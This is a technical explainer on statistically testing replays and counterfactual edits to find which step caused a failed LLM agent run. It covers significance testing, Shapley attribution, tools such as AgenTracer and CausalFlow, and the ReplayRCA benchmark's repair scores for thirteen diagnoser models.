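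| Success without the edit | Success with the edit | Replays of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 7 |
| 30% | 80% | 20 |
| 10% | 50% | 25 |
| 30% | 50% | 100 |

With five replays of each version, a developer can usually detect an edit that almost always works on a run that almost never recovers without it. But if the edit raises the chance of success from 10% to 50%, an improvement most developers would welcome, they will detect it only about 12% of the time, so a result that isn't significant is no reason to discard the edit.

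### Testing several edits

A developer who tests enough useless edits will eventually find one that passes. If each has probability α of passing by chance, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* passes is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. With the two-out-of-three rule, this gives:

| Useless edits tested | At least one passes, if p = 0.10 | At least one passes, if p = 0.277 |
|---|---|---|
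| 1 | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 10.7% | 56.5% |
| 10 | 24.7% | 87.5% |
| 20 | 43.3% | 98.4% |

DoVer tested an average of four edits per GAIA task from Who&When, and each additional attempt gives a rerun another chance to succeed by luck. The same problem arises when a developer keeps rewording one instruction until it works, as some of AGDebugger's users did.

Holm's correction is a standard way to allow for this. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and checks that the smallest is no more than 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next no more than 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With four edits, the smallest p-value must be 0.0125 or less. Five successes against one would no longer pass, but five against none (0.008) would. With seven or more edits, even five against none isn't enough, so the developer needs more replays.

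Testing in two stages often takes fewer replays. The developer makes a few replays of each edit, picks the edit that does best, and then tests it again with new replays. Only the new replays should count in the final comparison, because the chosen edit probably did well in the first stage partly by luck.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, show how large this effect can be. They restarted failed coding runs from many steps, without editing anything, to find where the agent's chance of success dropped most. They ran eight continuations from each sampled point, then raised the number to 32 on both sides of the largest drop. The final largest drop had 32 continuations on both sides in only 13 of 47 runs. In the others, the drop they had checked shrank, and a different one became the largest.

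Even with 32 continuations, each estimated chance of success has a standard error of about 0.08. Shen and colleagues used about 331 continuations per failed run, some of them to test steps that model judges had named. In simulations based on their measurements, the search found the exact step with the largest drop in that chance only 28% of the time. Most developers don't have the budget to search a whole run this way, so they have good reason to start from a shortlist of suspected steps.

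### Testing a lasting fix on other tasks

When testing a lasting fix, such as a sorting rule in the Orchestrator's prompt, on other tasks, the developer has to avoid counting repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that this produces unreliable p-values. In the extreme case, if a model gives the same answer to a question ten times, the ten results contain no more information than one, but a test that treats them as independent would count them as ten pieces of evidence.

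A simple solution is to average the repeats for each task and compare the averages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two setups on five tasks, with three repeats of each. In an earlier single run, one setup had scored 0.300 higher than the other on one task, which accounted for most of its overall lead. In the repeats, both setups scored 0.800 on that task every time.

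Small improvements take many runs to detect, even on a large benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of two percentage points between two agents on their 500 tasks takes about nine complete runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes about 36. An improvement of ten points usually shows up in a single run.

### A procedure for testing one edit

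1. **Write the rule first.** Before any replay, the developer records the step, the exact edit, the number of replays and the result that will count as a repair. The rule should cover crashes too. Luan and colleagues counted framework errors as failed repairs, while Shen and colleagues excluded continuations in which a process was killed and ran them again. Either can be reasonable, but choosing after seeing the results lets the developer favor the edit.
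2. **Restore the same checkpoint for both versions.** One version gets the edited instruction and the other gets the original, inserted in the same way. Everything else, including the model, the step limit and any human replies, stays the same.
3. **Run equal numbers and alternate them.** If all the unedited replays run in the morning and all the edited ones in the afternoon, a change to the website or the hosted model could look like an effect of the edit.
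4. **Finish the planned number.** Stopping at the first success is especially misleading. If an unedited replay has a 27.7% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed about 80% of the time.
5. **Check the fault in every successful replay.** The developer applies the same test to both versions, preferably using the tool log instead of the agent's own account.
6. **Repeat the winner.** If the edit was the best of several, the developer tests it again with new replays before relying on it.

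Invented results for the Yankees run show how the fifth step could change the conclusion. The developer replays each version ten times. The team reaches 519 eight times with the sorting instruction and once without it, for a p-value of about 0.005. But White's row appears on the screen in only six of the eight edited successes, and in the one unedited success. In the other two edited successes, the WebSurfer gave the right number without having seen it. If the developer counts only the supported answers, the result is six against one, and the p-value rises to about 0.06. The sorting instruction still looks promising, but the developer should plan a new, larger test instead of adding replays to this one until it passes.

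## Dividing the cause among several steps

When editing one step fixes a failed run, editing a different step could often have fixed it too, and researchers disagree about which step to call the cause. Some methods give each step a share of the responsibility instead of choosing one.

### One run, three decisive steps

Suppose the Yankees team also had a checker, an agent that approves answers before they go out. (Magentic-One has no such agent.) A short failed run might look like this:

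| Step | What happened | If someone corrects the step | If the same model redraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Orchestrator asks for the player with the most walks but doesn't mention sorting | The run succeeds | The run sometimes succeeds |
| 2 | The WebSurfer reports Jackson, the leader among the visible rows | The run succeeds | The run sometimes succeeds |
| 3 | The checker approves 525 because it matches the WebSurfer's report | The run succeeds | The run always fails |
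| 4 | The Orchestrator gives 525 as the final answer | The run succeeds | The run always fails |

The usual definition from Who&When picks step 1, the earliest step whose correction rescues the run.

Chen and colleagues would pick step 3, because they consider the WebSurfer's mistake recoverable until the agent responsible for catching it has acted. Their rule depends on what the checker should have done, even if it was unlikely to do it. This checker approves the number every time it is asked, so in practice the run could not be recovered after step 2.

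Shah would pick step 2, the latest step at which deciding again still helps, and calls it the point of commitment.

Each answer suggests a different change. For step 1, it is a better instruction, and for step 3, it is having the checker read the page itself. Step 2 is the last place where a retry alone could have worked, so it would be a sensible place to pause for human review.

The first definition also depends on how much the correction may contain. Replacing 525 with 519 at step 4 "corrects" the run, and a detailed enough plan at step 1 could make almost any run succeed. The earlier limits on hints therefore matter here too.

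If a run contains two mistakes that would each spoil the answer, no step meets the usual definition of the cause. *DCFA* (2026) instead chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) replaces the single answer with a set of plausible steps, each with a reason. A set is probably more useful to a developer making a shortlist.

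### Redrawing one step at a time

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, treats a run as a structural causal model. In such a model, a rule computes each variable from earlier variables and some random noise. For an agent, the rule for an action can be written as:

aₖ = f(sₖ, uₖ)

Here sₖ is everything the model receives at step k, and uₖ stands for the random draws it uses to pick its words. An intervention replaces one rule and leaves the others unchanged. Of the interventions described earlier, redrawing matters most here. It has the same model choose aₖ again from the same sₖ.

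To measure the effect of step k, Shah keeps all earlier actions as recorded, resamples step k and lets the agent continue to the end, repeating this to estimate how often the run fails. If 6 of 20 continuations fail, the estimated failure rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 52%. The original run failed, which counts as a failure rate of 100%, so the effect of step k is the difference between 100% and 30%, or 70 percentage points.

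These effects are hard to compare because redrawing an early step also redraws all the later ones. Suppose the Orchestrator opens the right website every time, and the WebSurfer then misreads the table half the time. Redrawing the harmless first step gives the WebSurfer another try at the table, so half the continuations succeed and the first step gets an effect of 0.50, the same as the misreading.

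Shah therefore ignores the size of the effects and picks the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. In a synthetic three-step run where the middle step decided the outcome, this rule correctly identified that step.

The rule can pick a different step if the developer runs fewer continuations. With 20 per step and an ordinary bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, at least four continuations must succeed for the interval to exclude zero. A late step with a true 10% chance of rescuing the run would get four or more successes only about 13% of the time, so the developer would usually miss it and name an earlier step.

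Comparing neighboring steps uses the same replays and gives more information. Redrawing step k + 1 keeps the original action at step k, so it serves as a no-change replay for step k. If 60% of continuations fail after redrawing step k + 1 but only 30% fail after redrawing step k, the original action at step k raised the chance of failure by 30 percentage points. Shen and colleagues made this kind of comparison to find the largest drop in an agent's chance of success.

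### Shapley shares for two joint mistakes

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if steps 1 and 2 are both bad, for instance when the WebSurfer misreads a table and the checker misses the error. Both steps were bad in the recorded run. If the model resamples either step, the new action is bad with probability q = 0.3, regardless of what happened at the other step.

If the model redraws both steps, the run fails with probability q² = 0.09. The two recorded actions together raised the chance of failure from 0.09 to 1, a total effect of 1 − q² = 0.91.

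The single-step effects add up to 1.61, much more than that. Redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2, so the failure rate falls to 0.09 and step 1 has an effect of 0.91. Redrawing step 2 alone lowers the failure rate to 0.30, an effect of 0.70.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's gains among its members, avoids this double counting. Let v(S) be the probability of failure when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the model redraws the others:

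- v(neither step) = q² = 0.09
- v(step 1 only) = v(step 2 only) = q = 0.30
- v(both steps) = 1

Now put the recorded actions back one at a time. If step 1 goes back first, it raises the failure rate from q² to q, a contribution of 0.21. If it goes back second, it raises the rate from q to 1, a contribution of 0.70. Its share is the average over the two orders:

[(q − q²) + (1 − q)] / 2 = (1 − q²) / 2 = 0.455

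Step 2 gets the same share by the same argument, and together they make exactly 0.91.

| How the effect is measured | Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw the step and everything after it | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Redraw only this step, keep the other one bad | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Redraw only this step, with the other one also free to vary | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Shapley share | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |

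Shah ran this example with a third step that had no influence. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and close to zero, and they summed to 0.909. With many steps there are too many orders to try, so the tool samples orders at random and pairs each with its reverse. It also reruns the continuations whenever a combination of steps repeats, because reusing old results would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

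The Shapley value is the only method of dividing an effect that has a certain set of properties, including that the shares sum to the total effect and that equal contributors get equal shares. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses the Shapley value to divide an effect among agents instead of steps. It lets some agents respond to a changed action while the others repeat what they did in the recorded run. Magentic-One has five agents, so there would be only 32 combinations of responding agents to test.

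With both versions, a recorded action may be impossible to repeat in a real run. To compute v(step 2 only), the developer has to redraw step 1 and then force the recorded action at step 2. If that action was a click on a link, the browser may now be on a page without that link. Shah validated both estimators only on synthetic models, which never have this problem and for which the right answer was known in advance.

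### How reproducible are step effects in practice?

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, measured step effects in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each of 172 steps, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, continued the run 16 times from the recorded action and 16 times from each of four alternatives. The effect of a step was the success rate after the recorded action minus the average rate after the alternatives. Nobody knows the true effects, so Zhang repeated all the measurements with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

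The two sets of measurements agreed fairly well on the size of the effects (correlation 0.74) but much less on the ranking of steps by importance (0.33). Agreement was somewhat better for rankings within a single run, which matter more to a developer. The two sets ordered 103 of 150 pairs of steps the same way, but this excludes another 108 pairs that were tied in at least one set. With 80 continuations per step, the uncertainty bounds excluded zero for only three of the 172 steps.

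Zhang also tried to repair 30 failed runs. One method picked the step where the model had been least confident and replaced the action there with the alternative that had done best in the first set of continuations. In the second set, this raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the recorded action. The gain was 3.3 points smaller when the step was chosen at random, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from finding a good action rather than the right step.

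### AgenTracer: correcting steps to make labels

Redrawing shows what the same model might have done. Other methods supply a better action and check whether the run then succeeds.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to label failed runs without human annotators. An analyzer, DeepSeek-R1, receives the trace, any error messages and the correct answer. Starting at the first step, it proposes a small correction that is not supposed to reveal the solution, and the system replays the run with it. If the run still fails, the analyzer moves to the next step. The search stops when a replay succeeds, and the step corrected in that replay becomes the label.

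They also take successful runs, insert an error at a random step and keep the runs that then fail. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six agent systems. These runs were used to train AgenTracer-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. During training, the model received about 61% of the credit for the step if it named a step one away from the label, and about 14% if it named a step two away.

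Training helped a lot. Without being given the correct answer, the untrained model found the right step in 3% of the Magentic-One failures in Who&When and 6% of the failures from generated teams. AgenTracer-8B found it in 21% and 37%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 19% and 39% in the same test, finding the right step in one fewer Magentic-One run than AgenTracer-8B and two more of the other runs, although the paper describes AgenTracer-8B as consistently better than large commercial models.

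The diagnoses also seem to help agents on later attempts. When three agent systems received AgenTracer-8B's feedback before each new attempt, their scores rose by 4.8 to 14.2 points. The comparison was with two other feedback methods, Self-Refine and CRITIC, not with plain retries.

The labels are less certain than the paper suggests, because each correction gets only one replay. Suppose a useless correction succeeds by luck 3.5% of the time, the average rate for unedited replays in Canale and Soulis's selected runs. The search would then have about a 51% chance of stopping at a useless correction within the first 20 steps. With inserted errors, a run may fail even though the insertion was harmless. In Luan and colleagues' study, more than half of the repeats of successful runs failed with no error added.

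Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, object that changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents, so AgenTracer's replays may not consistently point to the same step. The obvious remedy would be to replay each correction several times, with a control. Xia and colleagues instead have models judge from the log what a correction would have done, which avoids variation between replays but leaves the models' judgments untested.

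### CausalFlow: the smallest edit that works

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for repairs to failed runs of single agents. For every step except the final answer, a model proposes three corrections. The step scores 1 if at least one of them makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise. Among the corrections that work, CausalFlow keeps the one closest to the original text.

As explained earlier, a small edit is easier to interpret. But CausalFlow measures closeness by comparing the original and edited texts position by position, so adding one word at the start shifts everything after it and makes a tiny edit look like a complete rewrite.

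CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. The table compares it with two methods in which a model criticizes its answer and tries again:

| Benchmark | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection | How CausalFlow checked repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% | A model predicted the outcome |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% | Ran the program's tests |
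| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% | A model predicted the outcome |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web questions) | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% | A model predicted the outcome |

Of the 555 repairs, 354 are predictions that the run would have succeeded. On the one benchmark that used real tests to judge repairs, both simpler methods repaired more failures, though with larger edits. (The MBPP counts don't add up, since the paper lists 523 passes and 488 failures among 947 problems.) People checked 30 repairs from each of the two web benchmarks, and correcting for the mistakes they found lowered the repair rates to 19.9% and 38.4%.

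The prompt for generating the corrections contained the right answer and an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the success rate per correction by 21 points on SealQA Hard and 6 points on MedBrowseComp, made almost no difference on GSM8K, and raised the rate by 6 points on MBPP.

Some of the mathematics failures came from the recording format. CausalFlow requires the agent to write its work as typed steps. The agent solved 75.0% of the problems in that format, compared with 88.1% when it answered freely. The repairs brought the rate back to 88.1%. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge the initial drop, and it is a good reason to record ordinary behavior where possible.

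### A new continuation and a true counterfactual

Developers can replay a run from a given point with a clearer instruction to estimate how often runs succeed from there. This differs slightly from finding out whether the original run would have succeeded with that instruction, because a replay uses new random draws and may avoid a later mistake that had nothing to do with the instruction.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) stresses this difference between an intervention and a counterfactual. A true counterfactual changes the instruction but keeps the random draws the same. To do this with a language model, the developer has to separate the random draws from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which the Gumbel-max trick does. For each possible next token, the program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the token's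 probability, then picks the token with the highest total. This picks tokens with exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but the developer can save the random numbers and reuse them.

Suppose the WebSurfer chooses between "scroll" and "sort", and the original draws were 0.9 for "scroll" and 0.4 for "sort":

| Instruction | Probability of "scroll" and "sort" | Totals with the original draws | Choice |
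|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.54 and −0.80 | Scroll |
| Slightly clearer | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.21 and −0.29 | Scroll |
| Much clearer | 0.2 and 0.8 | −0.71 and 0.18 | Sort |

With the slightly clearer instruction, a new continuation would sort half the time. The counterfactual is that this WebSurfer would still have scrolled.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this procedure for text whose random numbers were saved. If nobody saved them, the Gumbel counterfactual method can infer random numbers consistent with the observed text. This method needs the model's probabilities for every token, so it suits models that the developer runs locally.

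The method favors whatever the model originally wrote. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that observing a token always raises its probability in the counterfactual. In long agent runs, once the new text differs by a word or two, the saved random number for the fortieth token applies to a different place in a different sentence, so it makes little sense to say the two runs had "the same luck". Shah considers sharing random draws across continuations a useful refinement but leaves it for later because it is hard to do when the conversations diverge. Random variation in what the web returns can't be repeated this way at all.

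For most debugging, this matters less than it seems. A developer choosing a lasting fix cares about future runs, which will have new random draws, so ordinary continuations are a suitable test. Shared draws would mainly help explain a particular incident, or reduce noise when two versions stay close together.

### What it costs to test every step

In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) say that the number of replays is proportional to T × F × N, where T is the number of steps, F the number of kinds of edit and N the number of repeats. A run of 60 steps is realistic, since the failed runs that Canale and Soulis used averaged 66 steps.

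Assume that a full run costs $3 and takes 20 minutes, roughly in line with what Fourney and colleagues say about Magentic-One, and that every step costs the same. A continuation from a randomly chosen step then costs about half as much as a full run. With one edit per step:

| Plan | Continuations | Equivalent full runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 edited and 5 unedited replays at all 60 steps | 600 | 305 | $900 |
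| 7 of each at all 60 steps | 840 | 427 | $1,300 |
| 20 of each at all 60 steps | 2,400 | 1,220 | $3,700 |
| 20 of each at 5 suspected steps | 200 | about 100 | $300 |

The first plan would take about 100 hours if the replays ran one after another, and it couldn't identify a step reliably. With 60 tests, Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.0008. Five successes against none gives a p-value of 0.008, which is too high, but seven against none would pass.

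These estimates are probably low because later steps usually have longer prompts. If a step's cost grows in proportion to its position in the run, every figure in the table rises by about a third. Trying three edits per step would roughly double the cost rather than triple it, because all three can share the same unedited replays.

Shapley shares are far more expensive. Sixty steps have about 10¹⁸ combinations, so the developer has to sample. Even 100 random orders with 10 continuations per combination would need 60,000 continuations, which would cost as much as about 30,000 full runs, or $90,000. CausalFlow cost around $85 for all four benchmarks, but its runs were mostly short and a model predicted most of the outcomes.

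A developer looking only for the point of commitment might try binary search, which needs about six restore points instead of 60. Binary search works only if the chance of recovery never rises again after it falls, but it can rise if an agent makes a mistake and then comes across better information.

Cha and colleagues try to predict which steps are worth replaying. They turn each trace into a graph of messages, tool calls and memory writes, and train a small model on 13 features, such as how central an event is in the graph. To get the training labels, they replay runs with one event removed at a time and measure how much the rest of the run changes. On types of trace the model hadn't seen, its top five picks contained 93% of the most influential events on average, with no replays. An earlier version with a simpler scoring rule found 73%.

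The saving may be smaller than it looks, because five random picks already found 45%, which suggests that many of the traces were short. In a 60-step run, five random picks would find about 8%. An influential event also isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, removing the user's question would change a run completely, but the question doesn't need correcting.

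## Judging diagnoses by whether their correction works

Most benchmarks for failure attribution check whether a diagnoser names the same step as an annotator. ReplayRCA (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) applies the diagnoser's correction and counts how often the run then succeeds. All its runs come from single agents, so it doesn't test whether a diagnoser can find which agent in a team caused the failure.

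### How the score works

The diagnoser reads a failed run and answers with one step, t, and one replacement action, a′. A program restores the state just before step t, carries out a′, shows the agent the result and lets the same agent finish the task alone. It does this five times, then makes five no-change replays with the agent's original action, aₜ. If Y is 1 when a continuation succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score is:

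score(t, a′) = (1/5) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/5) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

If four of the five corrected continuations succeed and one of the five unchanged ones does, the score is 80% − 20%, or +60 points. A correction that makes success less likely gets a negative score. A model's overall score, which Canale and Soulis call its causal repair, is the average over all the failed runs.

### The simulated back office

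The runs take place in OpsWorld, a simulation of an online shop's back office. The agent can read documents, look up customers and orders, issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust stock. It has to compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls or record damaged stock.

The tasks contain traps. In a late-delivery task, the agent may find an outdated policy next to the current one, two customers with the same name, and a dully titled memo that changes the promised delivery dates because of a strike. At the hardest of the six levels, some facts appear only in images, such as a handwritten date on a delivery slip.

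An exact checker compares the final state of the shop with the expected one. Refunds must be right to the cent for each order, and the cancellations, stock changes and required emails must also match. No language model judges the result. Canale and Soulis tested the checker on 720 tasks. A solver that knew the expected result passed all of them, and an agent that did nothing failed all of them. An agent is much less likely to pass this check by guessing than to guess a round percentage correctly, as happened with the Chicago snow question. But the checker doesn't examine the agent's steps, so an agent could break a procedure and still pass.

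Before each replay, the program repeats the recorded actions from the start and confirms that every result matches the original byte for byte. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that a weaker check, comparing restored copies only with each other, can miss a bad restoration. They saved 24 states of another simulated environment, in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each five times with the same random seed. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Rebuilding the state by repeating the recorded actions, as ReplayRCA does, matched the live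 run in all 24. OpsWorld's tools are also deterministic, so this problem shouldn't arise there.

### Choosing 62 stable failures

To collect failures, Canale and Soulis had small models make 792 first attempts at tasks from the three hardest levels. After each of the 124 clean failures, the same model tried the task twice more, and in 78 cases it failed at least two of its three attempts. The researchers then replayed each remaining run five times without changes, starting from its first irreversible action, such as a refund, and dropped any run whose replays succeeded more than once. This left 62 runs, 41 of them by the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

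The selection makes sense because a correction can't add much to a run that usually recovers without one. It also means the results apply to mistakes an agent tends to repeat, not to occasional slips.

Such failures may be hard to find in better agents. Qwen 3.8 Flash, the strongest model that attempted the tasks, produced only three repeatable failures in 210 attempts at late-delivery tasks. Each recovered in at least 60% of its no-change replays, so none qualified. Canale and Soulis designed the benchmark so that others could collect new failures as agents improve, but they haven't shown that this works.

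### One refund run and 13 diagnoses

In one 44-step run, a customer called Louis Michel was owed compensation for several late deliveries. The agent issued the last of his refunds at step 42, emailed him at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The checker found only one fault, a missing or incomplete email. Thirteen models diagnosed the failure:

| Diagnoser | Step | Replacement action | Successes with the correction | Successes with no change | Score |
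|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, including Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up order 53716 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up order 13801 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

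Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a step right next to the one most models chose, but its correction overpaid the customer by €9.60, which the agent couldn't take back. The checker had found no fault with the refunds, so €2.66 was the right amount, probably what remained under an annual cap on compensation. A benchmark that gave partial credit for naming a nearby step would have rewarded this diagnosis.

The no-change replays from step 42 kept the correct refund and let the agent write its email again, and three out of five succeeded. When replayed from step 43, which sent the original email again, the run succeeded only once. The bad email may therefore have been partly due to chance, and retrying from step 42 without changes might have been enough to fix the run.

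With only five replays of each version, the difference between looking up one order and looking up the other could easily be chance.

### Results for 13 models

The table gives each model's overall score and how often it chose the step that the other models chose most often.

| Diagnoser | Score | 95% interval | Chose the most common step | Reasoning tokens per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | +51.3 | 40 to 63 | 79% | 38,800 |
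| Kimi K3 | +48.4 | 38 to 59 | 74% | 12,100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +48.4 | 37 to 60 | 74% | 19,100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | 35 to 59 | 65% | 41,700 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | 35 to 55 | 84% | 3,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | +45.2 | 36 to 55 | 76% | 26,800 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +42.9 | 33 to 53 | 77% | 1,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +42.9 | 32 to 54 | 87% | 4,200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +42.3 | 31 to 53 | 63% | 25,400 |
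| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +38.4 | 28 to 48 | 56% | 1,100 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | 26 to 47 | 66% | 13,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +36.1 | 26 to 47 | 66% | 2,600 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | 22 to 43 | 68% | 3,900 |

The models' ranking means little, because none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after Holm's correction, not even the 19 points between first and last place. Canale and Soulis estimate that it would take about 84 failed runs to separate two models that are 10 points apart, and about 337 for a gap of 5 points. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all the runs a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of them. Its overall score changed by 3.5 points, but its scores on individual runs changed by 21 points on average. A developer with one failed run could therefore reasonably ask for several diagnoses and test more than one.

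The token limit also restricted some models' reasoning more than others'. Every model had a limit of 64,000 output tokens, and most ran at their highest reasoning setting. The Claude models ran one setting lower because they used all 64,000 tokens at the top setting. When Claude Haiku 5.5 ran at the top setting with a limit of 100,000, its score rose from +32.3 to +47.4, which would move it from last place to fourth. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave no answer for seven runs because its reasoning filled the limit. Those runs counted as zero, and excluding them would give it the highest score, +53.1.

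Unedited replays succeeded 27.7% of the time from random steps, but much less often from the steps that diagnosers chose, probably because those replays often repeated the mistake. DeepSeek V4 Pro's corrections had the fourth-highest success rate, 53.2%, but it ranked ninth after the success rate of unedited replays was subtracted, because it tended to choose steps from which the agent could recover unaided.

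The kind of failure mattered more than which model diagnosed it. In the 12 runs where the checker found a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email, the average score was +73.5. One correction can fix both, because an agent that discovers the missing refund may then send the right email. In the 13 runs with three or more kinds of fault, the average was +13.4. For five of the 62 runs, no model achieved a repair in any continuation.

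### Forcing a model to choose the last step

Naagarajan and Streif showed that always naming the last step does very well on some labelled collections. To see whether this shortcut also works on ReplayRCA, Canale and Soulis required GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step of every run but let it choose the action. Its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1 points.

Canale and Soulis conclude that the shortcut doesn't work, but the model kept more than 60% of its score. Many of these agents stopped too early, so replacing the final "task complete" with a missing refund or email can make the run succeed. When models chose the last step on their own, 90% of the corrected continuations succeeded. GPT-6.1 Sol had also read each run before choosing the action, so its correction wasn't based on position alone. A closer equivalent would apply the same correction to every run, such as making the agent read the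 current policy at the start, but they didn't test one.

### Repair scores and label agreement

ReplayRCA has no human labels, so for each model, Canale and Soulis treated the step most often chosen by the other 12 as the correct label. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this label most often, on 87% of the runs, but came eighth on repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was 0.43.

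This is weak evidence that the two abilities differ. With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.43 isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and the true value could also be much higher. The repair ranking is also unstable, which would lower its correlation with any other measure. On individual runs, corrections did better at the step models chose most often, averaging +48.1 compared with +30.5 at other steps, but the runs where models agreed may have been easier.

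The refund run shows more clearly that a label for the step isn't enough to distinguish a good correction from a bad one. Nine models chose the same step and all did well, but a tenth could have chosen it too and written another incomplete email.

Canale and Soulis also tested models as live supervisors. A supervisor could replace one irreversible action before it happened, but didn't know whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when diagnosing the 62 failures afterwards but only +30.6 when supervising the same runs live, so doing well at diagnosis doesn't guarantee doing as well at live supervision.

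Predicting failures accurately doesn't guarantee useful interventions either. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that was very good at predicting which runs would fail. When they used its predictions to warn agents or undo their last action, one agent's success rate on multi-step questions fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%. The interruptions derailed more runs than they rescued.

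### The best correction depends on who continues

A correction that works for one agent may not work for another. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, tested this on 60 failed runs by Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. For each run, they listed possible corrections, continued the run five times with each, and used the results to choose the best one. Corrections chosen using continuations by the larger Qwen2.5-14B raised the 7B model's chance of success by 25 percentage points less than those chosen using the 7B model's own continuations.

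Running more continuations with the 14B model improved the choice of correction only slowly. Using 20 per correction was about as good as using one from the 7B model. In one run, the best correction for both models was to go to the fridge, but it worked best at step 0 for the 7B model and at step 20 for the 14B model. The 14B model already succeeded from step 0 without help, so a correction there made no difference.

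A newer version of the same agent can be an even worse guide. After Liao and Liang trained the 7B model on successful repairs, they used the trained versions to choose corrections for the original model. This lowered the original's score by 55 to 60 percentage points. The trained versions no longer needed most of the corrections, so they could not identify which ones the original needed.

The loss was smaller elsewhere. In a simulated shop, the loss from choosing with the 14B model was 0.07 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. On customer-service tasks, where even the best choices added little, the loss from choosing with a larger model was only 3 percentage points.

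ReplayRCA avoids this mismatch because the agent that failed also continues the run. Its scores therefore measure how well diagnosers help three small models, and the best corrections for a stronger agent might be different. Similarly, if a developer replaces the WebSurfer's model after a failure, a correction tested with the old model needs testing again.

### What labels still offer

In the earlier example of an agent that skips the refund policy and later issues the wrong refund, ReplayRCA accepts a correction at either step. This suits someone who wants to rescue runs, but Canale and Soulis agree that studying the causes of failure also requires labels.

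Labels can also record who was supposed to catch a mistake, as those of Chen and colleagues do. Correcting the agent that made the mistake could earn as high a repair score as correcting the checker, so the score wouldn't show that the checker needs work.

Some failures need more than one correction. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that looks for every minimal set of changes, up to a fixed size, that would make a run succeed. Replaying one change at a time did not find all of these sets in any of the 90 constructed cases. ReplayRCA gives every diagnoser zero on a run that no single action can fix, even a diagnoser that correctly identified all the mistakes.

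A third advantage is that labels don't require a working replay. An annotator can still read a failed run after the websites and databases it used have changed. Inserted errors, like those behind the 12,326 failures in *Who&When Pro*, don't even need an annotator, although the insertions can leave the giveaway marks described earlier.

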